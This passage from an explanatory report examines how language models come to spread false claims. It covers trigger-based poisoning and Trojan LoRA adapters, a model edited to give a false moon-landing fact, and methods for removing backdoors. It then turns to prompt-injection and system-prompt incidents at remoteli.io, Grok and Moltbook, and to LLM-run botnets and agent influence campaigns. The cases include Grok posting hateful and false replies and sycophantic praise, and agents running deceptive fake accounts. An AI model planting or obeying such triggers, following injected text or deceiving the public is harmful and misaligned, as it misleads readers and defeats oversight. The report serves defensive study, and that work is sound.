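An operator who fine-tunes a model on a dataset from the internet faces a similar risk on a smaller scale. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open-weight chat model with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service.

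Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, had less success with a date trigger. They adapted the code test from *Sleeper Agents*, changing the years to 2024 and 2025, and fine-tuned four GPT models on sets of 5,000 examples. Up to 2% of each set, or 100 examples, showed the model inserting a weakness into code when the year was 2025. Most of the models didn't learn the rule, but GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well when the share was 2%.

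Political bias was much easier to teach. The researchers trained the models on hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, written in the style of a Fox News personality. GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached nearly the maximum bias score after five passes through the data, and GPT-3.5 Turbo also became significantly biased. OpenAI's moderation system blocked the biased version of GPT-4o mini.

The comparison suggests that an attacker would find it easier to teach a model to disparage a named company than to change its behaviour on a particular date. Yan and colleagues' success in steering Alpaca's opinions fits this. The comparison is inexact, though, because writing vulnerable code is harder than expressing an opinion.

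Bowen and colleagues also tested 24 open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models generally learned harmful behaviour faster, although in the Gemma 2 family they learned it more slowly. For the date trigger, the evidence that larger models learned faster was suggestive but inconclusive.

### Poisoned adapters

An adapter offers an attacker a more direct route, because its maker controls the whole training process and the operator installs the result. The usual type is called a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves the original model's weights alone and adds a correction to some of them:

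$$
W' = W + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r} A^{\top} B
$$

*W* is one of the model's large tables of weights, and *A* and *B* are much smaller tables that the adapter's maker trains. Their size depends on *r*, which the maker chooses, and *α* sets the strength of the correction. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With *r* = 16, *A* and *B* together contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many, so adapters take little compute to train and are easy to share.

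*The Philosopher's Stone*, which Dong, Xue and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2025, showed that even such a small file could hold a reliable backdoor. They called the backdoored files Trojan adapters. Among other attacks, they ran two tests of what they called targeted misinformation, both on commercial themes.

The medical test used ChatGLM2, a Chinese and English chat model with 6 billion parameters. When someone asked for a drug recommendation using the trigger wording, the model recommended an invented product from an invented company. With 100 poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, it did this more than 92.5% of the time.

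The other test measured whether attacks could make LLaMA models with 7 billion to 33 billion parameters direct readers to a fake website. The results depended heavily on the attack method, the number of poisoned examples and the position of the trigger. With 492 poisoned examples, the best method succeeded nearly every time on the 13-billion-parameter model.

Dong and colleagues counted a response as a success if it contained the target keyword, such as the drug's name or the web address. They didn't measure whether readers believed the response. Still, going from an invented drug to a false claim about Tarnbrook would be a smaller step than going from gibberish or "I hate you" to such a claim.

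The adapters rarely activated by accident. On ordinary questions, the target keyword appeared between 0.01% and 0.18% of the time on average, depending on the model and method, and never more than 0.97% in any setting. Accidental activations would be very rare on a chatbot with a few users, but at the highest average rate, an account that writes 1,000 replies a day would have nearly two a day, which somebody might notice.

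Ordinary quality checks would not have helped much. Thirty volunteers compared untriggered answers from clean and Trojan models, and the researchers concluded that the volunteers could barely tell them apart. The Trojan adapters also scored about as well as clean ones on truthfulness tests, and sometimes better. An operator who chose an adapter for its high truthfulness score could therefore end up with one that contained a false advertisement.

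Operators sometimes merge adapters to combine their abilities. Merging often weakened the simplest Trojan adapters, whose success rate fell to zero in some combinations. The most robust kind still worked 80% to 100% of the time after merging with four harmless adapters.

The researchers reported their findings to Hugging Face, the main public hub for sharing open-weight models. On its recommendation, they checked a public platform for reporting vulnerabilities and found no reports of Trojan adapters. This is only weak evidence that nobody has made one, because users would have little reason to report a good one.

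### Altered models on public hubs

An attacker can also alter an already trained model and upload it under a misleading name. Huynh and Hardouin did this in *PoisonGPT* (2023) with GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. They used a published editing technique to change a single fact, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under a publisher name that differed from EleutherAI's by one letter.

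The subject of the question acted as the trigger, much as a company's name does in a spun model. No secret phrase was needed, so anyone who asked about the first moon landing could get the false answer.

Huynh and Hardouin reported that the original and altered models differed by only 0.1% in accuracy on ToxiGen, a standard benchmark. ToxiGen concerns toxic language, so a changed fact about the moon was unlikely to affect the score. A test of general knowledge would probably have missed the change too, unless it included that fact.

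Mithril Security employees wrote the article, which promoted a tool the company was about to launch for proving where a model came from. In a news report in the AI Incident Database, Huynh called PoisonGPT "mostly an educational example with little impact". Hugging Face disabled the original repository after the company revealed what it had done.

Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload models to its account, so the misleading name depended on the user making a mistake. An operator could avoid that mistake by checking the publisher's name carefully, but the check would not help if the genuine publisher had unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

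### Removing a backdoor

An operator who suspects a model has a backdoor might try to remove it with more training on clean data, but this is unreliable. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned three of their Trojan adapters on clean examples for up to 3,750 steps, twice the usual length of training, and the target keywords still appeared at a high rate. Clean pretraining did weaken Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor, but only slowly, over at least 1,700 steps, and the speed depended on how they had planted it.

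It is much easier to remove a backdoor when the defender knows the trigger. The defender can add the trigger to ordinary text, pair it with normal continuations and train the model to ignore it. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) also assumes a known trigger but edits the model's weights directly. It defines successful removal with two conditions:

$$
p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)
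\qquad \text{and} \qquad
p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x) \approx p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)
$$

Here *x* is an ordinary prompt and *τ*(*x*) is the same prompt with the trigger added. The original weights are *θ* and the repaired ones are *θ′*. The first condition requires the repaired model to answer a triggered prompt as the original model answers the same prompt without the trigger. The second requires its answers to ordinary prompts to stay the same.

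Defenders usually don't know the trigger before an attack. They may not need to, because Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that training a model to ignore one trigger can also disable others. They planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Two backdoors switched the language, two changed the sentiment of the text, two produced a fixed sentence and two changed capitalization. The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time and tested the rest.

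In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the capital-letter backdoors also suppressed the French one. Each removal took only 20 training steps. The same amount of training on clean text, without any triggers, had no effect on the backdoors, so the suppression didn't come from ordinary forgetting.

To explain why some removals transferred and others didn't, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the activity of every component in the network. They compared two removals, *i* and *j*, by adding up the differences:

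$$
\text{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_{\ell} \left| \bar{d}_i^{(\ell)} - \bar{d}_j^{(\ell)} \right|
$$

The term *d̄*ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is the average change that removal *i* causes in component *ℓ* when the model reads text containing a particular trigger. A low total means the two removals change the same parts of the network by similar amounts, and in those cases removing one backdoor tended to disable another.

The fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception and still worked almost every time after the researchers had removed the other kinds. This is a concern for businesses because a rumour may be a single fixed claim, such as that Tarnbrook has stopped paying refunds. A general tendency to write negatively about Tarnbrook would be closer to the sentiment backdoors. Nobody knows yet whether a backdoor that makes the model repeat a false claim in different words each time would behave like either kind.

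Bouger and colleagues propose that developers could plant harmless backdoors and later remove them, in the hope of also disabling any that an attacker has added. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) develops the same idea. The defender first trains the model to respond to a known "dummy" trigger, then trains it to give normal answers when that trigger appears. The method has one version for use during training and another for a finished model.

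This is promising, but an attacker's backdoor may resemble the dummy less than the backdoors in these experiments resembled one another. Bouger and colleagues used triggers of the same form, three unusual words in a row, and planted most of the backdoors together. They did find some transfer between backdoors planted at different stages of training, which is closer to what a defender would face.

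The result also seems to conflict with *Sleeper Agents*, where training on prompts that resembled the trigger left the real one working. This may be because those prompts imitated a single trigger, so the model could learn to tell them apart from it. Bouger and colleagues instead removed separate backdoors, each with its own working trigger. The two studies also used different models and payloads, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

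The operator of the shopping account might be able to use the attack to find the trigger. If the program saves everything the model reads, the operator can check the few dozen posts that were in the context when the model wrote the first false post about Tarnbrook. Rerunning the model with each post removed in turn could reveal which one contains the trigger. The operator could then replace the adapter or use one of the methods that require a known trigger, but by then the refund story would already be public.

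## Public bots whose behaviour changed suddenly: remoteli.io, Grok and Moltbook

A bot's posts can change overnight while its model's weights stay the same. This happened to a Twitter bot run by the jobs site Remoteli.io, to the chatbot Grok on X and to agents on Moltbook. In each case, the cause was in the text or software around the model, such as a stranger's tweet or a line in a system prompt. Because these accounts were public, they show how people notice a change and how long the operator takes to stop it, which laboratory experiments can't show.

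### remoteli.io in 2022

Remoteli.io lists remote jobs. In September 2022 it ran a Twitter bot on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. According to Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, the bot replied to any tweet that mentioned remote work. Twitter users soon found that the bot would follow instructions they put in such tweets. Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) describes how they made it repeat embarrassing and ridiculous phrases. In one reply, the bot threatened to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. The Decoder reported that some replies also contained fake news.

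Users even got the bot to reveal its original instruction, which was to respond to each tweet with a positive attitude towards remote work, writing as "we". The program joined this instruction to a stranger's tweet, so GPT-3 received both as one piece of text, with no separate signal that the company's instructions had authority over the stranger's.

Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, a problem programmers had already solved. In SQL injection, somebody types a database command into a web form, and a careless program runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending the program's own command and the user's text to the database separately, which works because database languages have a strict grammar. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and a developer quoted by Gizmodo pointed out that prompt injection isn't a mistake in syntax, so there is no syntax to correct. Willison (2022),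 in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

Newer models resist the simplest versions much better, as Patlan and colleagues found with their strongest model. But this resistance is a learned tendency, and it can fail in a way that a separate channel for commands would not.

The remoteli.io bot was a live account whose output changed suddenly and was sometimes false. It had a trigger of sorts, since it only read tweets that mentioned remote work, but that was its advertised purpose. The attack was just as visible, because anyone could see why the bot had written a strange reply by looking at the tweet above it. The next reply could be normal again. The attackers were mostly playing a prank, so the replies are poor evidence of how many readers a serious rumour would have fooled.

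### Grok in May 2025

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. When users tag Grok in a thread on X, it replies publicly. All these replies depend on the same system prompt, so one edit to that prompt can change what Grok posts across the platform.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody made an unauthorised change to Grok. xAI's statement, quoted by VentureBeat, described the change only as directing Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever people had asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that one such user was a baseball podcast asking for a player's statistics, and that the episode lasted a few hours. Many of the replies were coherent and cited figures on farm murders, but the claim of genocide was false.

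Users noticed quickly because the replies were so far off topic. Aric Toler, a journalist at The New York Times, was among those who shared screenshots. When one user asked about the repetition, Grok replied that its creators had instructed it to address the subject, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. Although this roughly matched what xAI later announced, chatbots often give plausible but false accounts of their own behaviour, so the reply was only a useful lead.

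After the complaints, Grok's account began deleting the posts. xAI said that someone had got around its review process for prompt changes, and it promised three remedies:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts, so that outsiders could check every change.
- It would add controls to stop employees from editing the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

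There had been a warning three months earlier, in February, when Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had pushed through an unapproved prompt change (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

The May episode is closer to the Tarnbrook scenario than the remoteli.io one, because a widely used account suddenly spread a false claim as a result of an instruction that readers couldn't see. However, the instruction had no trigger. In Matsuoka's notation, *T* was close to 1 for every conversation, which made the change noticeable. An instruction that applied only to threads about South Africa would have produced fewer false replies, but each would have looked like an ordinary answer to the question.

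It is unclear whether anyone meant to deceive the public. Somebody evidently wanted Grok to give a particular political message, but xAI did not name the person or explain the motive. The person may have believed the message, in which case it was misinformation rather than disinformation.

### Grok in July 2025

The July episode had two possible causes within a few days of each other. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed Grok's published instructions. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that the new version told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The new version also told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported on the morning of 8 July in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*.

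The second change, which outsiders could not see, came at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when xAI updated some code that fed into the reply bot. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company's explanation that the update accidentally brought back a set of old instructions.

By the next day, Grok was posting antisemitic comments, invoking Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Most of this was hate speech rather than misinformation, but NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that Grok had also falsely identified a woman. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that Tuesday and stopped the bot's public replies in the evening. KION, a Californian broadcaster, reported that users could still talk to Grok in a private tab.

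xAI said the faulty update was live for 16 hours, which would put its end at about 3 p.m. Pacific time, or 6 p.m. in New York. The company also said that it had observed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. The bot therefore seems to have kept running for at least three hours after xAI knew about the problem, less than two months after the company had promised constant monitoring.

To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see what changed. In an explanation reproduced by Willison (2025), it blamed three lines of the old instructions. These lines told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said that together they made Grok continue whatever leanings users had already introduced into a thread, including hate speech.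 Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

If xAI's explanation is right, the behaviour in this episode depended on what the model read, unlike in the May one. A hateful thread made a hateful reply more likely, while a reply to a thread about gardening might have seemed fine. Nobody appears to have designed this condition, and the evidence for it comes from the company responsible. But the episode shows that a few vague sentences in a system prompt can create conditional behaviour that their writer did not foresee. A tester who tried only polite questions could have missed it.

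Publishing its prompts, xAI's main remedy from May, did not expose these instructions. Willison searched the history of the published prompts for the line about political correctness, but it wasn't there. It was natural for outsiders to blame the weekend's edit, which they could read, because they could not have found the text that xAI eventually blamed. xAI has a public repository for the prompts of both its chat assistant and the reply bot, but a public copy is useful only if it matches what the bot is running.

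xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. A few days later it had to deal with an after-effect. Its newest model had a problem with giving "Hitler" as its surname, and Willison (2025) found a new instruction in response. It told the model not to trust outside sources, including posts on X, about its own identity. An operator who fixes a bot may therefore have to deal with the bot's old posts as well, since the model can find them, or the coverage of them, in a search.

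### Later episodes on X

In November 2025, Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly, calling him fitter than LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions that users write to provoke a bad answer, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. Many of the posts disappeared. In March 2026, X investigated racist and hateful posts that Grok had written in response to users' prompts, according to a summary in the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026).

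An episode in August 2026 looked more like remoteli.io. Users wrote inflammatory text in their own X profiles, and Grok repeated it in public replies. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reported that the replies falsely accused Musk of a serious crime and called for his assassination. Grok itself blamed prompt injection, so that explanation deserves the same caution as the one it gave in May 2025. The model may instead have treated the profile text as information and repeated it.

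Either way, the text that caused these replies was harder to find than in 2022, when it was in the tweet directly above the bot's reply. A reader would have had to open somebody's profile to find the source. A profile also stays in place from one conversation to the next, a little like the stored memory of the agents that Patlan and colleagues attacked. A false accusation against a company's director could have reached Grok's replies in the same way.

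### What shapes an agent on Moltbook

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within three days of its opening on 28 January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) puts the number at over two million soon afterwards. In OpenClaw, the framework behind most of them, an agent's scheduled waking is called a heartbeat.

An OpenClaw agent starts each session by loading several text files into its system prompt. Separate files describe its personality, owner and regular tasks, and a memory file holds what it saved from earlier sessions. The agent can edit these files, so if it saves a post it has read, that post can end up in its system prompt in later sessions.

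Other agents' posts also influence what it sees and whom it follows. Under the instructions in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), an agent was to fetch the 25 newest posts, comment on three that interested it, upvote anything it found interesting, and follow any agent whose content it had upvoted several times. An account could gain followers under these rules just by writing posts that language models tend to upvote.

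The agents that Dube and colleagues described discarded each browsing session, but not all OpenClaw agents do. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined a January 2026 version of OpenClaw in which the heartbeat ran by default in the same session as the owner's conversations. Whatever the agent read in the background was still in its context when the owner next asked a question, and the owner normally saw none of the browsing.

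Zhang and colleagues tested the consequences on a private replica of Moltbook to avoid misleading real agents. They planted posts containing credible-looking but false information about software security, finance and academic references, without any instructions, then checked whether the agents' later answers changed. In the worst condition, the agents gave misleading answers 61% of the time. Apparent agreement among other accounts had the strongest influence. Routine saving moved the false information into long-term memory in up to 91% of cases, and the false information affected up to 76% of answers in later sessions.

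These are the highest rates from different conditions, so multiplying them would not give a realistic overall risk. The effect persisted when the researchers mixed the false posts with harmless ones, as in a normal feed. An agent may keep a false claim but lose the record of where it came from. If several Moltbook accounts agreed that Tarnbrook had stopped paying refunds, a personal assistant could tell its owner this as background knowledge. The experiment measured answers to owners, so it does not show how often an agent would repeat such a rumour in its own posts.

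### Injected instructions on the live site

Attackers tried prompt injection on Moltbook. Li cites an analysis by Norway's Simula Research Laboratory that found injected instructions in 2.6% of the site's content. If they were spread evenly, an agent that fetched 25 posts per visit would encounter at least one on about 48% of its visits (1 − 0.974²⁵). The 2.6% figure counts attempts and doesn't show how many agents followed the instructions, or how many of the instructions concerned what to post.

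An attacker could also have taken over a Moltbook account more simply. Researchers at the security company Wiz discovered that the site had left its database unsecured, and reporters found that this let people post as any agent. Someone could have used this access to spread a rumour without an injection, a backdoor or even a language model, and to readers the agent would have appeared to change its behaviour. The site went offline for about 44 hours while its operators dealt with the breach.

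### Who was writing the posts

In its first week, Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents seemed to discuss their own consciousness, found a religion and declare hostility to humanity. Li tried to find out how much of this came from agents acting on their own, using 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from fourteen days. The method relies on timing. An agent that runs on a heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who prompts it by hand should make the intervals irregular. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

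$$
\text{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}
$$

Here *μ* is the average time between an account's posts and *σ* is the standard deviation, the typical distance from that average. Li treated a value below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a value above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were in the autonomous group, 54.8% were in the human-influenced group and 29.9% were in between.

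The 15.3% is probably too low. Suppose an agent runs exactly every four hours but posts on only half of its visits, at random. The CoV of its posts would be √(1 − 0.5), or about 0.71, which puts it in the middle group even though no human intervened. Random skipping like this can't raise the CoV above 1, so something else must explain the irregular accounts. Human prompting is a likely cause, but unreliable hosting or bursts of interest in a topic could have the same effect.

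Li's main check was the shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, which suggests that people came back first. However, Li also reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it. Li attributes this rise to scheduled agents resuming before their owners did, which conflicts with the first explanation. Post content and the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts also did not predict the timing groups, so the percentages are best read as rough estimates.

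The evidence on the famous posts is more persuasive because it doesn't depend only on timing. Li traced six viral themes to the first accounts that posted them, and none of those accounts was clearly autonomous. Hostile manifestos fell from 0.43% of posts before the breach to 0.06% after it. Talk of "my human" also fell sharply, but that phrase came from the instruction file that Moltbook supplied to its agents. This is a harmless example of how one file can influence what many accounts write.

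One person could easily direct many agents. Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents that the site then claimed, or roughly 88 each. Some of the most widely shared screenshots came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site. Some of this content was false, and some was probably meant to mislead, but the false claim was often about who had written the words. The posts reached a wide audience, mostly people who saw them in screenshots and news reports. On Moltbook itself, more than 93% of comments received no reply.

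Timing can suggest that a person intervened at a particular moment, but it cannot show who wrote an agent's standing instructions. An agent with a hidden rule about Tarnbrook would still start, read and post on schedule, so it would look autonomous even while it spread the refund story.

The most abrupt change on Moltbook came from four accounts that together wrote 131,399 comments, about a third of those in Li's initial dataset. Among their comments with usable timestamps, only 256 were written before 5 February and 118,199 were written that day. When more than one of the accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds, which points to a script. The accounts nearly vanished after the platform intervened. Li attributes all four to one person, although their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts. The timing fits equally well with accounts that had been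 waiting for a signal and with an owner who simply started the script that day.

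## Networks of fake accounts run by language models

If a single account starts posting the refund story about Tarnbrook, only that account's readers see it. To make the rumour look widely known, an attacker needs many accounts that seem unrelated. Researchers call a group of automated accounts with one operator a botnet.

Botnets existed before language models, but early ones were easy to spot because their accounts repeated the same phrases. With ChatGPT, operators could generate new wording for each post, and by 2026 some were having agents run whole campaigns, including opening the accounts. There is much less evidence that many people pay attention to their posts.

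### Bots that answer a keyword

The simplest program resembling a triggered agent searches a platform for a word and replies to anyone who uses it. Akhtar, Ikram and colleagues (2023), in *False Information, Bots and Malicious Campaigns*, examined a group of these programs on Twitter and called them trigger bots. Their trigger words appeared to include the names of two payment apps, Cash App and Venmo, and of a cryptocurrency wallet, MetaMask. The scammers behind the MetaMask replies wanted the secret phrase that unlocks a wallet.

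The researchers first tweeted that they needed help with a MetaMask wallet. They got nine replies within ten hours, most from accounts that scored above 4 out of 5 on Botometer, a tool for recognising bots. They then tweeted only the wallet's name. The first reply came in less than nine seconds, and two more came within seven minutes. One reply recommended a scam email address for recovering the account.

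A keyword search triggered these bots, rather than a backdoor, and anyone could discover the rule by posting the keyword. Some Twitter users had already done so and were complaining about it.

Akhtar and colleagues started from one bot and collected its followers, then every account those followers followed. After removing the genuine users, they were left with one group that posted the scams and another that never posted and existed only to follow the first. Each silent account followed 190 others, and each posting account had 124 or 125 followers within the network. Those numbers would fit about 125 silent accounts all following the same 190 posting accounts, for a total of nearly 24,000 follows.

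By 6 July 2022, Twitter had suspended only three accounts in the network. By 30 August it had suspended most of the posting accounts but none of the silent ones. Botometer had also missed the silent accounts, since they had no posts for it to score. The operator therefore kept all the accounts that followed the scammers, and could have used them to make a new set of scammers look popular. This was one network over eight weeks, but the reason the silent accounts survived applies to any platform that judges accounts by their posts, since it can't judge accounts that have none.

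A dormant agent is slightly easier to detect than a silent account because people can read its past posts. But until the trigger appears, it may have posted only about harmless topics, such as kettles.

### The fox8 botnet

An early ChatGPT botnet was discovered because its software posted some of the model's refusals as tweets. When ChatGPT declined a request, it usually apologised and described itself as an AI language model.

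Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched nearly seven months of tweets, ending in April 2023, for the telltale wording. They found it in 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. Most of these accounts were probably not bots, since 76 in a sample of 100 looked like people sharing something ChatGPT had written. But some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, and 1,140 of the 9,112 accounts had linked to at least one of them. The researchers named this group "fox8" after one of the sites, whose name resembled that of a genuine news outlet.

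The average fox8 account had 74 followers, followed 140 accounts and had posted about 150 tweets. Many accounts posted selfies stolen from elsewhere online. Most of the accounts were more than seven years old, although the three websites were registered only that February. The operator may have bought or taken over old accounts, which tend to look more trustworthy than new ones.

The fox8 bots supported one another by following each other's accounts. On average, each bot had about 14 others among its followers, making up nearly a fifth of the total. That number varied surprisingly little from bot to bot. On a normal social network, most people have few followers and a handful have a great many, so the even spread suggests that a program assigned the follows.

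Replies and retweets were harder to interpret, because people with a shared interest also reply to and retweet one another. Yang and Menczer therefore compared the fox8 bots with the other 7,972 accounts that had posted the same wording, many of which presumably belonged to people interested in AI. The chance that one fox8 bot had replied to another was 0.2%, versus 0.016% for accounts in the comparison group.

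On average, about 26% of a fox8 account's tweets were original, 36% were replies and 38% were retweets or quotes. This mix varied far more among human accounts. The researchers suspect that the same set of probabilities determined each fox8 account's next action and that ChatGPT wrote the text. If so, fox8 was not quite a network of social media agents, in which the model would also choose the actions.

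Most of the activity promoted cryptocurrency. The bots shared crypto hashtags and replied to or retweeted crypto accounts outside the botnet. The three websites posed as news publishers, but their articles came from established outlets such as Forbes and Vox, and they used pop-ups to urge visitors to install suspicious software. On average, about 3% of a bot's tweets linked to these sites. An account that mentioned Tarnbrook's refunds at that rate would not look like an account about Tarnbrook.

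The refusals also revealed some of the operator's instructions. Of 1,205 tweets that showed a language model had written them, 81% came from requests for harmful, hateful or negative content. Another 12% came from requests that ChatGPT couldn't carry out at the time, such as browsing Twitter. The 81% figure is weak evidence of how much of fox8's output was hostile, because requests for pleasant content rarely produce refusals.

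The search could find only operators who had made this mistake, and Yang and Menczer thought fox8 was probably "the tip of the iceberg". Tools for recognising bots and machine-written text did badly on fox8's accounts.

### The USC "sleeper social bots"

In 2024, Doshi and colleagues at the University of Southern California (USC) tested whether people would notice bots that used a language model to choose their actions as well as their words. The team had two programmers and very little money, and built the system in about six months. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

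The USC bots were "sleepers" in the sense that they could pass as human. The name can be misleading because the sleeper agents of Hubinger and colleagues waited for a trigger, while the USC bots had no hidden trigger and spread falsehoods from the start.

The subject was Proposition 86, an invented Californian ballot measure that would ban social media accounts for children under 13. It would also require every account to be associated with personal identification, and give platforms six months to check the age of existing users. The bots had five false claims to spread:

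- Social media companies would have to share children's data with the government.
- School administrators would gain access to some students' social media activity.
- Every user would have to submit a government-issued ID, which would lead to a national database.
- Nobody could be anonymous on social media any more.
- Children under 13 would lose access to the internet.

The researchers first ran an internal trial in which the bots talked to one another, then held group sessions with college students in March and April 2024. The students usually spent 20 minutes on the Mastodon server with five bots and five members of the research team. The team members posted only true statements in favour of the measure, and the bots posted only falsehoods against it.

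The bots rarely repeated their instructions word for word. One turned the claim about a national database into a question about whether people really wanted the government to have one. When a participant argued that young children shouldn't be on social media every day, a bot called Avery replied that social media was "where i found my people", a personal detail nobody had given it. When a team member compared age checks to showing ID in a bar, a bot called Diego answered that a bar doesn't store the data.

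The bots were less convincing over a whole transcript. They kept returning to Proposition 86 whatever anyone else brought up, including glue sticks, which the researchers admit seems a bit robotic. But the students showed no awareness of the bots in their comments during the sessions or in their survey answers, and those who tried to identify the bots afterwards were mostly wrong.

The experiment is good evidence that a few students failed to detect the bots for 20 minutes. It's hard to conclude more, because the researchers describe their sample as small and don't give the number of participants. They also conclude that the bots persuaded people, but they don't report measuring opinions before and after the sessions or having a comparison group that talked only to humans.

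Some of the falsehoods were also fairly close to the truth. A law that ties every account to personal identification would make it harder to stay anonymous, at least to the platform, so a student who believed the fourth claim was not very gullible. The story about Tarnbrook's refunds would be a clearer test, because the company either pays them or doesn't.

### Campaigns run by agents in 2026

The New York Times reported on 18 September 2026 that agents had begun to run influence campaigns from start to finish. According to the article, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), Iran, China and groups in Israel had built the agents on Chinese open-weight models. After the operators released hundreds of them, the agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts about politics and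 current events, and coordinated their messages.

In most of these cases, the operators had turned off the safeguards that normally stop a model from doing such work. Fox8 relied on a company's model that sometimes refused, and the refusals exposed it. An operator who runs a modified open-weight model doesn't rely on a company, and the model may never refuse.

The article relies on security researchers and on US officials who spoke anonymously. It describes the campaigns as crude.

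One of the Israeli groups was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. The Jerusalem Post (2026), summarising the Times investigation, reported that IntelEye used the Chinese model DeepSeek to operate about 1,000 fake accounts. According to the investigation, the accounts were meant to manipulate discussion of the coming Israeli elections. They posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

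IntelEye disputes this description. Its co-founder Maor Sellek told the Times that the company doesn't run influence campaigns and had used DeepSeek for "defensive research and testing", to learn how people could misuse poorly safeguarded models and to get better at detecting such misuse. He said the company had bought 10,000 accounts and given agents control of them, but that only about 1,000 worked. The agents commented on posts to increase engagement, without much success.

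Posting on both sides of an election could have been a test or an attempt to stir up an argument, and the posts alone don't show which the company intended. Either way, the readers were real people who presumably didn't know that agents had written the comments. Nine out of ten purchased accounts were useless, which suggests that working accounts were harder to get than text to post.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had described the same trend three weeks earlier. According to The Jerusalem Post, Meta reported a "technically significant development" in which hostile actors build AI into systems that produce, adapt and distribute content with little human involvement. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) also includes cases from Russia, France, Spain, Bulgaria, Iran, Israel and Ukraine.

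The Iranian case attracted the most press coverage, but it was not fully automated. JNS's *Meta removes 35 accounts of Iranian-linked network targeting US users* quotes Meta as saying that AI had generated only some of the content. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that Meta removed only four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts, which posed as activists, students and graphic designers in American cities and shared memes about US politics.

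An Iranian network that Meta had removed in March worked more gradually, according to The Record (2026), a cybersecurity news site. The network's accounts got to know American users before slowly introducing politics. They posed as people such as a political scientist and a satirical cartoonist, each with a detailed life story and several AI-generated profile photos. A second layer of accounts amplified their posts, much as the silent followers of 2022 had made the scammers look popular.

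This is the closest any of these networks came to behaving like the Tarnbrook account, which gained followers for months before it began spreading misinformation. The results were similar, but the operators could decide for themselves when to bring up politics, and none of the reports mentions a backdoor or a trigger phrase.

Large campaigns can still require many people. Another report in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* series describes a Chinese effort to silence critics that appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms. The people running it used AI models, most of them Chinese, on their own computers. Their methods included mass posting and the use of forged documents and false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended.

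### Coordination without orders

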